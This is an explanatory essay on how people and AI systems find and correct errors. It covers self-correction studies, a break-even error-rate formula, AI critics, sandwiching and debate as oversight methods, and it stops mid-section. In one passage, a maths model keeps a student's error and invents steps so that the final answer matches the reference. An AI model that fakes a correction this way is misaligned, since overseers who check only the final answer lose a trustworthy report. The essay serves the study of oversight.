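Knowing the location of an error clearly helped, but the paper's title slightly overstates how well the models could correct errors. Most of PaLM 2's wrong answers stayed wrong even when it had the exact location of the error. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, by comparison, resolved 88% of the defects they noticed. Tyen and colleagues showed that locating errors was an important obstacle, but the models of 2023 also had difficulty correcting them.

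Locating mistakes also appeared to be a skill that a model could learn separately. The researchers trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the puzzles and tested it on the fifth. It did better than the larger model in four of the five cases, though it was still wrong most of the time.

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested whether models find mistakes more easily when given a correct solution. They gave six models incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and asked them to identify the first wrong step. On problems for schoolchildren, the best model was right 55% of the time without a reference solution and 64% with one. On harder problems, the figures were 43% and 50%. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

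A reference solution helped less than one might expect because it often solved the problem differently from the student. A student might introduce an unknown x and take six steps where the reference took three, so the two solutions had few lines in common. The researchers therefore asked each model to rewrite the reference to follow the student's method and change only what was wrong. For one of the weaker models, Llama3-70B, this raised accuracy on the easier problems from 50% to 61%. A correct solution close to the student's draft helped because most of the remaining differences were the student's mistakes.

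A model's ability to solve a problem hardly affected whether it could locate the error in someone else's attempt. The clearest example was Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for mathematics. It solved most of the problems but was among the worst at finding errors, and the reference solutions sometimes made it even worse. When it had to correct a student's solution, it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later so that the final answer matched the reference. In one case, it made no such mistake when it solved the problem by itself. Anyone who checked only the final answer would have thought the correction had worked.

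This separates models from the people in *Looks Fine to Me*, among whom the better programmers also caught more defects. People may learn to write code and to find defects together, since people learning to program spend much of their time looking for their own mistakes. A developer can train a model heavily on producing right answers and much less on examining wrong ones.

Researchers now test AI agents on finding and repairing bugs in large working systems. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) asks agents to diagnose real failures in software that runs across many computers. It gives them the evidence that engineers had, such as error logs and descriptions of the symptoms, but removes later comments that reveal the cause. *DDBench* (2026) also asks for a repair, and uses 60 past bugs from 13 such systems. It varies how much evidence an agent gets beyond the symptoms, such as logs or records of what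 the program did. If an agent can repair a bug only with the logs, it could already write the patch and lacked only the evidence of where to put it.

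## When a correction makes the work worse

The code review experiments measured how many flawed programs people repaired. But an overseer also receives correct drafts, and since she doesn't know which ones they are, she may change some of them too. A proofreader who thinks the "principal" of a loan is a misspelling of "principle" will put an error into a correct sentence. If most drafts are already correct, a few changes like this can outweigh all her repairs.

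### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of drafts that are flawed before the overseer sees them. If d is her detection rate and r her repair rate, she fixes a share dr of the flawed drafts. Let f be the chance that she alters a sound draft, and h the chance that the alteration breaks it. She then breaks a share fh of the sound drafts, and the error rate after her review is

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fh.

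Her review helps only if she fixes more drafts than she breaks, so e × dr must be larger than (1 − e) × fh. Rearranging this gives

e > fh / (fh + dr).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the share of flawed drafts is lower than this, the work would be better without her.

Suppose that d = 0.4, r = 0.87, f = 0.05 and h = 0.5. The first two numbers are close to what the programmers achieved with silent defects, and the other two are invented. This overseer fixes 34.8% of the flawed drafts and breaks 2.5% of the sound ones, so the break-even rate is 0.025 / 0.373, or about 6.7%. The table shows her results for 1,000 drafts.

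| Flawed before review | Fixed | Newly broken | Flawed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 20 | 150 |
| 67 | 23 | 23 | 67 |
| 40 | 14 | 24 | 50 |
| 20 | 7 | 25 | 38 |

Her skill and care are the same in every row, and only the quality of the drafts changes. In the last row, her corrections nearly double the number of flawed drafts.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that revise answers. For every wrong answer to fix, the model has three right ones it could spoil when 75% of answers are right, and 19 when 95% are right.

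The break-even rate moves if the overseer gets better at some part of the job, or if some errors matter more than others:

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| She alters half as many sound drafts | 3.5% |
| She notices twice as many flaws | 3.5% |
| She repairs every flaw she notices | 5.9% |
| She notices and repairs every flaw | 2.4% |
| An original flaw costs ten times as much as one she introduces | 0.7% |
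| A flaw she introduces costs ten times as much as an original one | 42% |

The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of fh to dr, so halving false alarms lowers it exactly as much as doubling detection, assuming she acts on every false alarm. Which improvement helps more depends on how many drafts are flawed. If 200 of the 1,000 drafts are flawed, doubling detection fixes another 70, while halving false alarms saves 10. If 20 are flawed, doubling detection fixes another 7, while halving false alarms saves 12.

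A false alarm does no damage if the overseer never acts on it, as when a mathematician objects to a correct proof and then withdraws the objection. But an overseer who acts on false alarms can do harm even if she repairs every real flaw. If she breaks 2.5% of the sound drafts, she makes the work worse overall whenever fewer than 2.4% of the drafts were flawed to begin with.

Repeating the review doesn't help with this. If the four numbers stay the same, the error rate moves towards the break-even rate. It falls from 20% to 15% to 12% if the first drafts were poor, and rises from 2% to 3.8% to 4.9% if they were good. In practice the numbers may get worse, since the easy flaws are fixed first. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that language models got worse at recognising correct answers as they repeatedly checked their own work, although overall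 they still fixed more than they broke.

Breast screening shows how much the harm from each kind of error can matter. In Britain two people normally read each mammogram. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI tool, using past images from 45,602 women. Pairs of human readers then settled the disagreements, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed the cases where the woman was marked for recall in both readings.

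This last review spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer a recall. It also dismissed about 117 women who had cancer or whose cancer was found within about three years, including 93 whom the AI had recalled. The review prevented far more errors than it caused, but it did more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than 33 times as bad as a needless recall. However, the AI had not always recalled these women for the right reason. In 36 of 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's location, the AI had pointed to the wrong place.

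### Fixes that were themselves faulty

The 87% repair rate in the example is no worse than what professional programmers achieve when they fix known bugs in large systems. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after the release of four operating systems, including Linux. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users, so the repair rate was 85% at best. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, 39% of the fixes were incorrect.

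The formula can understate the harm of a botched repair because it assumes the repair leaves the draft only as flawed as before. In practice, a botched repair can leave the old bug in place and add a new one.

Developers who had never touched the files they were fixing made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code makes incorrect fixes more likely, but to be sure we would also need to know what share of the correct fixes came from such developers.

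### Models that spoiled their own right answers

Damage to sound work is easier to measure in language models than in people, because researchers can ask a model to reconsider hundreds of answers that it already had right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, so a request to reconsider pushed the model towards one of them.

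Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, so it revised only wrong answers. This set f to zero in the formula. Under these conditions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%.

GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before the review and 183 afterwards. Reitich worked out that it must have fixed between zero and nine of its nine wrong answers and spoiled between 8 and 17 of its right ones. Even if it had fixed all nine, it would still have ended up worse off, because it would have spoiled 17 of its 191 right answers (9%).

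Newer models do better, especially where they can check an answer step by step. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models correct their own answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, the family of puzzles that includes the dinner party. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% right to 94% on these puzzles. It fixed almost three-quarters of its wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, probably because solutions to these puzzles are easy to check.

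On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model fixed 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, correction improves accuracy only if more than 65.9% of the first answers are wrong. The actual figure was 65%, so accuracy fell slightly, from 35% to 34.5%.

Accuracy can rise even when revision spoils many correct answers. After revising its answers to expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%, although it spoiled 27% of its right answers and fixed only 16% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because about two-thirds of its original answers were wrong, so it had more answers to fix than to spoil. If it revised at the same rates on questions it usually got right, its accuracy would fall.

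Better models may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in how it set up the problem. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% after three rounds, while DeepSeek's stopped rising after one, at 20%. If that pattern holds more widely, then as models improve, the share of flawed drafts falls while the break-even rate rises. But these models are old, and Stav and colleagues' puzzles show that the type of task can matter more.

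Some apparent corrections in this literature may only be clearer statements of the same answer. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) point out in *The Calibration Floor* that a program usually has to extract the model's answer from a longer text, and counts it as wrong if it can't find one. If the model states its answer more clearly the second time, it appears to have corrected itself. Two very large models gained up to 27.5 percentage points on some tasks in this way, but in the cases where the program could extract both answers, the gain was exactly zero. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters also rarely changed their answers. The smallest models changed theirs much more often, and frequently for the worse.

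An overseer can also do more damage when she sees more material. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When it also saw material that another model produced about the task, it broke 100.

### Doctors who overrule correct advice

A doctor deciding whether to keep an AI system's diagnosis is in much the same position as an overseer reviewing a draft. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose ear disease from 100 images, first on their own and three months later with an AI system's suggestions. The system alone was right 95% of the time.

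| Clinicians | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% |

The AI helped every group a great deal, but no group did as well as the AI alone. The clinicians rejected its suggestion in 104 of the 499 cases where it conflicted with their first diagnosis, and they were right in only 33 of those. The professors rejected it most often, which may be why they did worse with its help than the senior residents did.

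The test put the clinicians at a disadvantage in some ways. They saw a single still image and could not examine the patient, and the researchers had kept only images on which two specialists agreed. The clinicians also worked quickly, spending a median of three seconds per image. Still, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar result for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

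Overruling an AI makes sense when it is usually wrong. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a deliberately sensitive AI setting flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra look. Readers dismissed all but 55, mostly within a minute, and found 11 cancers among the rest. Nearly all the flags must have been false, so dismissing one was far more likely to correct an error than to introduce one.

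### When the person is weaker than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

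The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time, both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, which is worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds.

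The AI made mistakes equally often in both tasks, so the difference must come from what people did with its answers. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, they had to correct at least 63% of its mistakes. On the reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgement.

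Reitich found a similar asymmetry between two language models. Working alone on the same 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 got 84% right and Mistral got 35%. When Llama read Mistral's worked solutions, its score fell to 67%, because it got 32 problems right that it had missed alone but 114 wrong that it had solved. Mistral's score rose to 85% when it read Llama's solutions.

These findings may not apply to an overseer who could not have produced the draft, even though she is by definition the weaker party. The meta-analysis required a score for people working alone, so it left out tasks that people can do only with an AI's help. About 85% of the results also came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Somebody who must pick one of two labels can't keep most of the AI's answer and fix one part of it, as Rebecca Green did with her letter. On tasks that involved creating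 something, the person and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but this could easily be chance.

Human and AI judgements can also be combined without giving either the final decision. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of over 40,000 diagnoses found that pooling the judgements of doctors and AI models gave better results than using either group alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. A weak overseer may therefore be more useful as one vote among several than as the person who decides.

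### Chess players with engines

Chess offers a longer record of people trying to improve on a machine. In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, and people call a team of humans and computers a centaur. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an event, beating teams of strong grandmasters. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, far below master level, so they could not have found the winning moves by themselves. Their contribution must have been in how they used the computers. Computers playing without human help did poorly in the same event. Two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware, both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

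Two years later, the machines were closer to matching centaur teams. A 32-processor computer playing alone came first among 112 participants in a qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But a centaur team won the final, and three others finished half a point behind. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel particularly credits their opening preparation.

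The best figures come from a 30-player tournament in 2014. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, a lead of about one point in every ten games. They had White more often, which helped, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Anson Williams's centaur team went on to win the tournament.

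According to Nickel, people helped by comparing chess engines that disagreed, giving critical positions more time and steering towards positions that suited them. They also made operating mistakes, used up time and sometimes interrupted an analysis that would have found the best move. In one game a player trusted engines that rated a position as a draw, and missed a winning queen check that Stockfish, a popular engine, needed three minutes to find on an ordinary computer.

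Records are sparser after that. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for centaur players, mentions another big event in 2017 but complains that the later tournaments lacked continuity. Engines have become far stronger since 2014, and a lead of one point in ten games was already small, so these results are weak evidence of whether a person can still improve on an engine's moves.

### Leaving a draft alone, replacing it or testing the repair

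The formula assumes that the overseer acts on every suspicion and that every change she makes goes through. Neither has to be true. She can *abstain*, leaving the draft as it is when she isn't sure. If she acts on a share a of the real flaws she notices and a share b of her false alarms, the break-even rate becomes

b × fh / (b × fh + a × dr).

In the example, acting on 80% of the real flaws and 30% of the false alarms would lower it from 6.7% to 2.6%. But if she can't tell the two apart, a equals b and nothing changes. The programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident, so this is a real worry. Chen and colleagues found that language models also had trouble benefiting from abstaining. Small models could have gained from it, but their confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong. Larger models' confidence was more informative, but they changed so few answers that abstaining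 could help little. Abstaining was even marginally worthwhile in only one of the combinations of model and task tested.

She can also ask for another draft instead of correcting this one. Suppose the new draft is as likely to be flawed as any other, and she accepts it without a further check. Replacing a flawed draft then succeeds with chance 1 − e, and replacing a sound one does damage with chance e. In the formula, r becomes 1 − e and h becomes e, and the condition reduces to

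d > f.

If the overseer asks for a new draft instead of correcting the one she suspects, there is no longer a break-even error rate. Asking again helps whenever she rejects a larger share of the flawed drafts than of the sound ones, however good the drafts are. In the example, with 20 flawed drafts in 1,000, replacing the ones she suspects would reduce the number of flawed drafts to about 13, while correcting them herself would raise it to 38. If 400 were flawed, correcting would be better, leaving 276 compared with 316, because many of the replacements would also be flawed.

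Asking the producer again helps only if it is not an adversary and does not get the same problem wrong every time.

The last option is to *test* a repair and go back to the original draft if it fails. If the test passes a share s of the successful repairs and a share t of the changes that broke something, the break-even rate becomes

t × fh / (t × fh + s × dr).

A test that lets through 95% of the successful repairs and 20% of the harmful changes would lower the rate in the example to 1.5%. A test that catches every harmful change would lower it to zero, as the correct answers did for GPT-4. A weak test hardly helps. The tests that the professional engineers started from let through about nine in ten of their incorrect patches. A test that let through the same share of harmful changes would lower the rate only to 6.2%.

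*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available. Unreliable feedback can make correct work worse by prompting needless corrections. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem where a model's first solution passed all the official tests, including the hidden ones, but failed another set of tests generated from an unreliable reference program. Estimating how far to trust each reference program greatly reduced the number of correct solutions that the system tried to fix.

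## AI help in finding flaws

The programmers who noticed a silent defect usually fixed it, but most of those who missed one had never checked the part of the task that contained it. A hint about where to look could therefore have helped them a great deal. A language model can give such hints by critiquing a draft. The overseer then judges whether each reported flaw is real, which should be easier than finding flaws unaided.

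### What the person still has to judge

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. A user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT wrote code that checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". A second model, trained to criticise code, quoted the line and commented that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. For instance, a file in "/safedir-old" would pass.

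Someone who cannot program can follow this explanation and see that the flaw is real, even if she would never have thought of it. The comment also recommended a safer command, which she would have to test or take on trust.

A reviewer who uses a model to find flaws can go wrong by accepting a flaw the model invented, dismissing a real one, or treating the model's list as complete and no longer looking for flaws herself. Suppose she notices 40% of flaws without help, the model points out 60%, and she accepts 90% of its valid criticisms. If she checks everything else as carefully as before, she finds 70% of the flaws (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). If she relies on the model alone, she finds only 54%. With a weaker model that points out 40% of the flaws, relying on it alone would leave her at 36%, which is worse than having no help.

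False criticisms matter too. Suppose that half of the sound drafts attract one, and that she accepts one in five of these and changes the draft. She now alters 10% of the sound drafts, compared with 5% in the earlier break-even example. If everything else in that example stays the same, and her detection rate is 70%, the results for 1,000 drafts are:

| Flawed before review | Flawed after review without the model | Flawed after review with the model |
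|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 118 |
| 40 | 50 | 64 |
| 20 | 38 | 57 |

In every row, she finds many more flaws with the model's help. But when the drafts are already good, the extra false alarms do more damage than the extra detection prevents.

### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test of such help, as part of the same OpenAI project that split one summary into six tasks. They asked labelers to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. Some labelers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by a model and could adopt any of them with a click, then edit it. Those with help listed about 50% more flaws. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

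A longer list could simply mean that people accepted bad criticisms. To check this, the researchers had some labelers write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers found 27% of these planted flaws without AI help and 45% with it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged every critique of them, and considered 73% of those made without AI help valid, compared with 71% of those made with it.

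The model therefore hardly changed the proportion of invalid criticisms, but their number rose because there were more criticisms in total. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. All of these summaries contained a planted flaw, so the figures don't show how often the model would lead people to criticise a sound summary.

Many of the extra flaws were minor, and the labelers could write such summaries themselves. The researchers had also told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed. So the experiment is better evidence that critiques make up for limited attention than that they make up for limited ability.

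### Flaws that a model detects but cannot explain

A critique can help only with flaws that the model can put into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model generates answers, discriminates between good and bad ones, and critiques them.

To put the three on one scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in different ways:

- *Generation:* they took one of the answers at random, which shows how good the model's answers usually are.
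- *Discrimination:* they took the answer that the model itself rated as less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Critique:* the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious and valid each criticism was, and the researchers took the answer that came off better.

The *generator-discriminator-critique gaps* are the differences in quality between the chosen answers. If discrimination picks better answers than chance does, the model can detect, to some extent, when its own work is poor. If discrimination also picks better answers than critique does, the model's rating reflects something that its critiques do not convey to a person.

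Discrimination and critique both beat a random choice, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and 3-SAT puzzles, but critique did better on adding six-digit numbers and answering questions about a text. For summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique was about as large for big models as for small ones.

Some of the gap for summaries may be harmless. A model might classify a summary as flawed because its style matches that of a labeler who tends to write flawed summaries, without detecting any flaw in this one. These models were also early ones, trained only to imitate people's critiques. But the gap matters for correction in particular, because an overseer who learns only that a draft is probably flawed can ask for a new one but doesn't know what to change.

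### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. Since the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

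The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

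Both models invented bugs and complained about trivial things far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but said they didn't know which setting would be best for users. The table above suggests that longer critiques are more suitable when the code is wrong more often.

In another condition, contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. They kept or deleted its comments more often than they reworded them or added their own. The resulting reviews were more complete than those by people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those by people working alone.

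The person in such a team mostly filters out bugs the AI has invented, which is useful. But these contractors could program, and the experiment doesn't show how well someone who can't would tell an invented bug from a real one. The programs were also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that spread over many lines, which are harder to explain in a comment.

The critic also found problems in work that people had already approved. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, they asked a person to re-check the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the person found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened 6% of the time.

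Part of that difference must come from the critic choosing which answers to look at again, so the difference doesn't measure how much a critique helps someone judge a given answer. About three-quarters of the critic's warnings did not lead to a substantially lower rating, though some of those may have been correct but minor.

### Testing oversight with people who know less

The labelers and contractors in these experiments could do the work they were checking. Sandwiching experiments test people who can't, using a model that knows more than the participants but less than experts. In Ajeya Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Doctors would grade the result, and the group could then try a better method. The hope is to find methods that work the first time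 without grading, because nobody could grade a system that outperformed the best doctors.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced experts. One task used exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. All questions had four answer options.

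| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90% | 94% |

The participants found sensible ways to check the model's answers. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text for it. For the exam questions, some asked about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the model's answers were consistent.

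These results come from only eight people. The researchers left out one of the five participants in each task, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and so did not need the model. The others saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer normally doesn't. Even when the group's vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on exam questions and 12% on story questions.

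A later paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), suggests a less encouraging explanation for the exam results: participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This could be enough to explain their scores. Someone who scores 57% on four-option questions, and guesses whenever she doesn't know, knows about 43% of the answers. If she copied the model's answers to the remaining questions, and 57% of those were right, she would score about 76%, almost exactly what the participants got.

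This calculation is a little generous, since questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. Recchia and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but long conversations still did not reliably expose the model's mistakes. If people were mainly adding their own knowledge, the benefit will shrink as models acquire that knowledge.

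### Debates between two experts

A single critic might invent flaws or leave out important ones. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy called *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

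*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that the software guaranteed were genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

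Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but had language models do the arguing. To make the models more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most convincing. All the judges in this table are people choosing between two answers.

| Who argued | Correct with debate | Correct with a single adviser | Correct without help |
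|---|---|---|---|
| Students and researchers (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | About 50%, by guessing |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | About 50%, by guessing |
| Persuasive models (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Debate didn't help with GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Adding an opponent helps more when the adviser is good at misleading people.

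Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when language models were the judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. If this also holds for people, debate has an important advantage over a single critic, because it would work better as systems get better at arguing.

Michael and colleagues also examined the debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A debate could have more than one of these problems. Judges can avoid the last problem by waiting for another round.

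In both studies, the debaters knew more than the judge because they had the story, and a genuine quotation could settle many disagreements. An overseer who lacks expertise in mathematics or medicine may not understand the evidence even when she sees it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of model judges in which debate did not consistently beat answering directly when there was no hidden text.

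Carro and colleagues then tested 507 people in experiments without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

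Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 57.6%. The gain is encouraging, but the result is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many participants started with a false belief, so a debate that only left everyone guessing would have raised accuracy to about 50%. Groups that voted, with more weight for confident members, did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The researchers describe this as evidence that the benefit of debate carries over to related statements, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

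Weaker models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, found model judges more accurate than people. After a debate, models that played the part of particular people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

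### When the overseer already knows the model's answer

Unlike the judge in a debate, an overseer usually knows which side the AI system would have taken by itself, because she has its draft in front of her. She also knows that the system is usually right. This makes her prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-option questions that were hard to answer without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right. All participants could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

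The arguments for both sides made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. But these were only a quarter of the questions, and the researchers found no overall advantage. The gain on these questions may matter more to an overseer than the overall score, because she can improve on the model only where it is wrong.

In a second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and checked them online. Half also received the model's advice on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who checks a few true statements in a flawed answer, but not the false one, may reasonably trust the answer more.

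### Whether people and models can catch each other's mistakes

If people and models make different mistakes, combining them well could beat both, which researchers call *complementarity*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) looked for it in fact-checking by showing people eight different selections from a model's output, which included its search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts, and by trying a one-round debate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier study achieved complementarity, but that just showing people the model's output was often ineffective.

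Xu and colleagues then tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 participants on a wider range of tasks, with 1,886 questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the questions used to test ways of combining their answers, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using each side's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy by just 0.4 points over the model alone, to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was of little use in deciding when to ask a person.

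They also tested two kinds of help on 191 questions where the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of this gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. The 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant.

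In the other, the model split each question into smaller ones, proposed answers, and asked people about the answers it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual questions. It didn't help with the three deception tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the model broke down the subject matter of a conversation, which didn't help people decide whether the speaker was being deceptive.

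The largest study so far, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many of the tasks resembled real oversight, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Three people answered each item, and the study used their most common answer.

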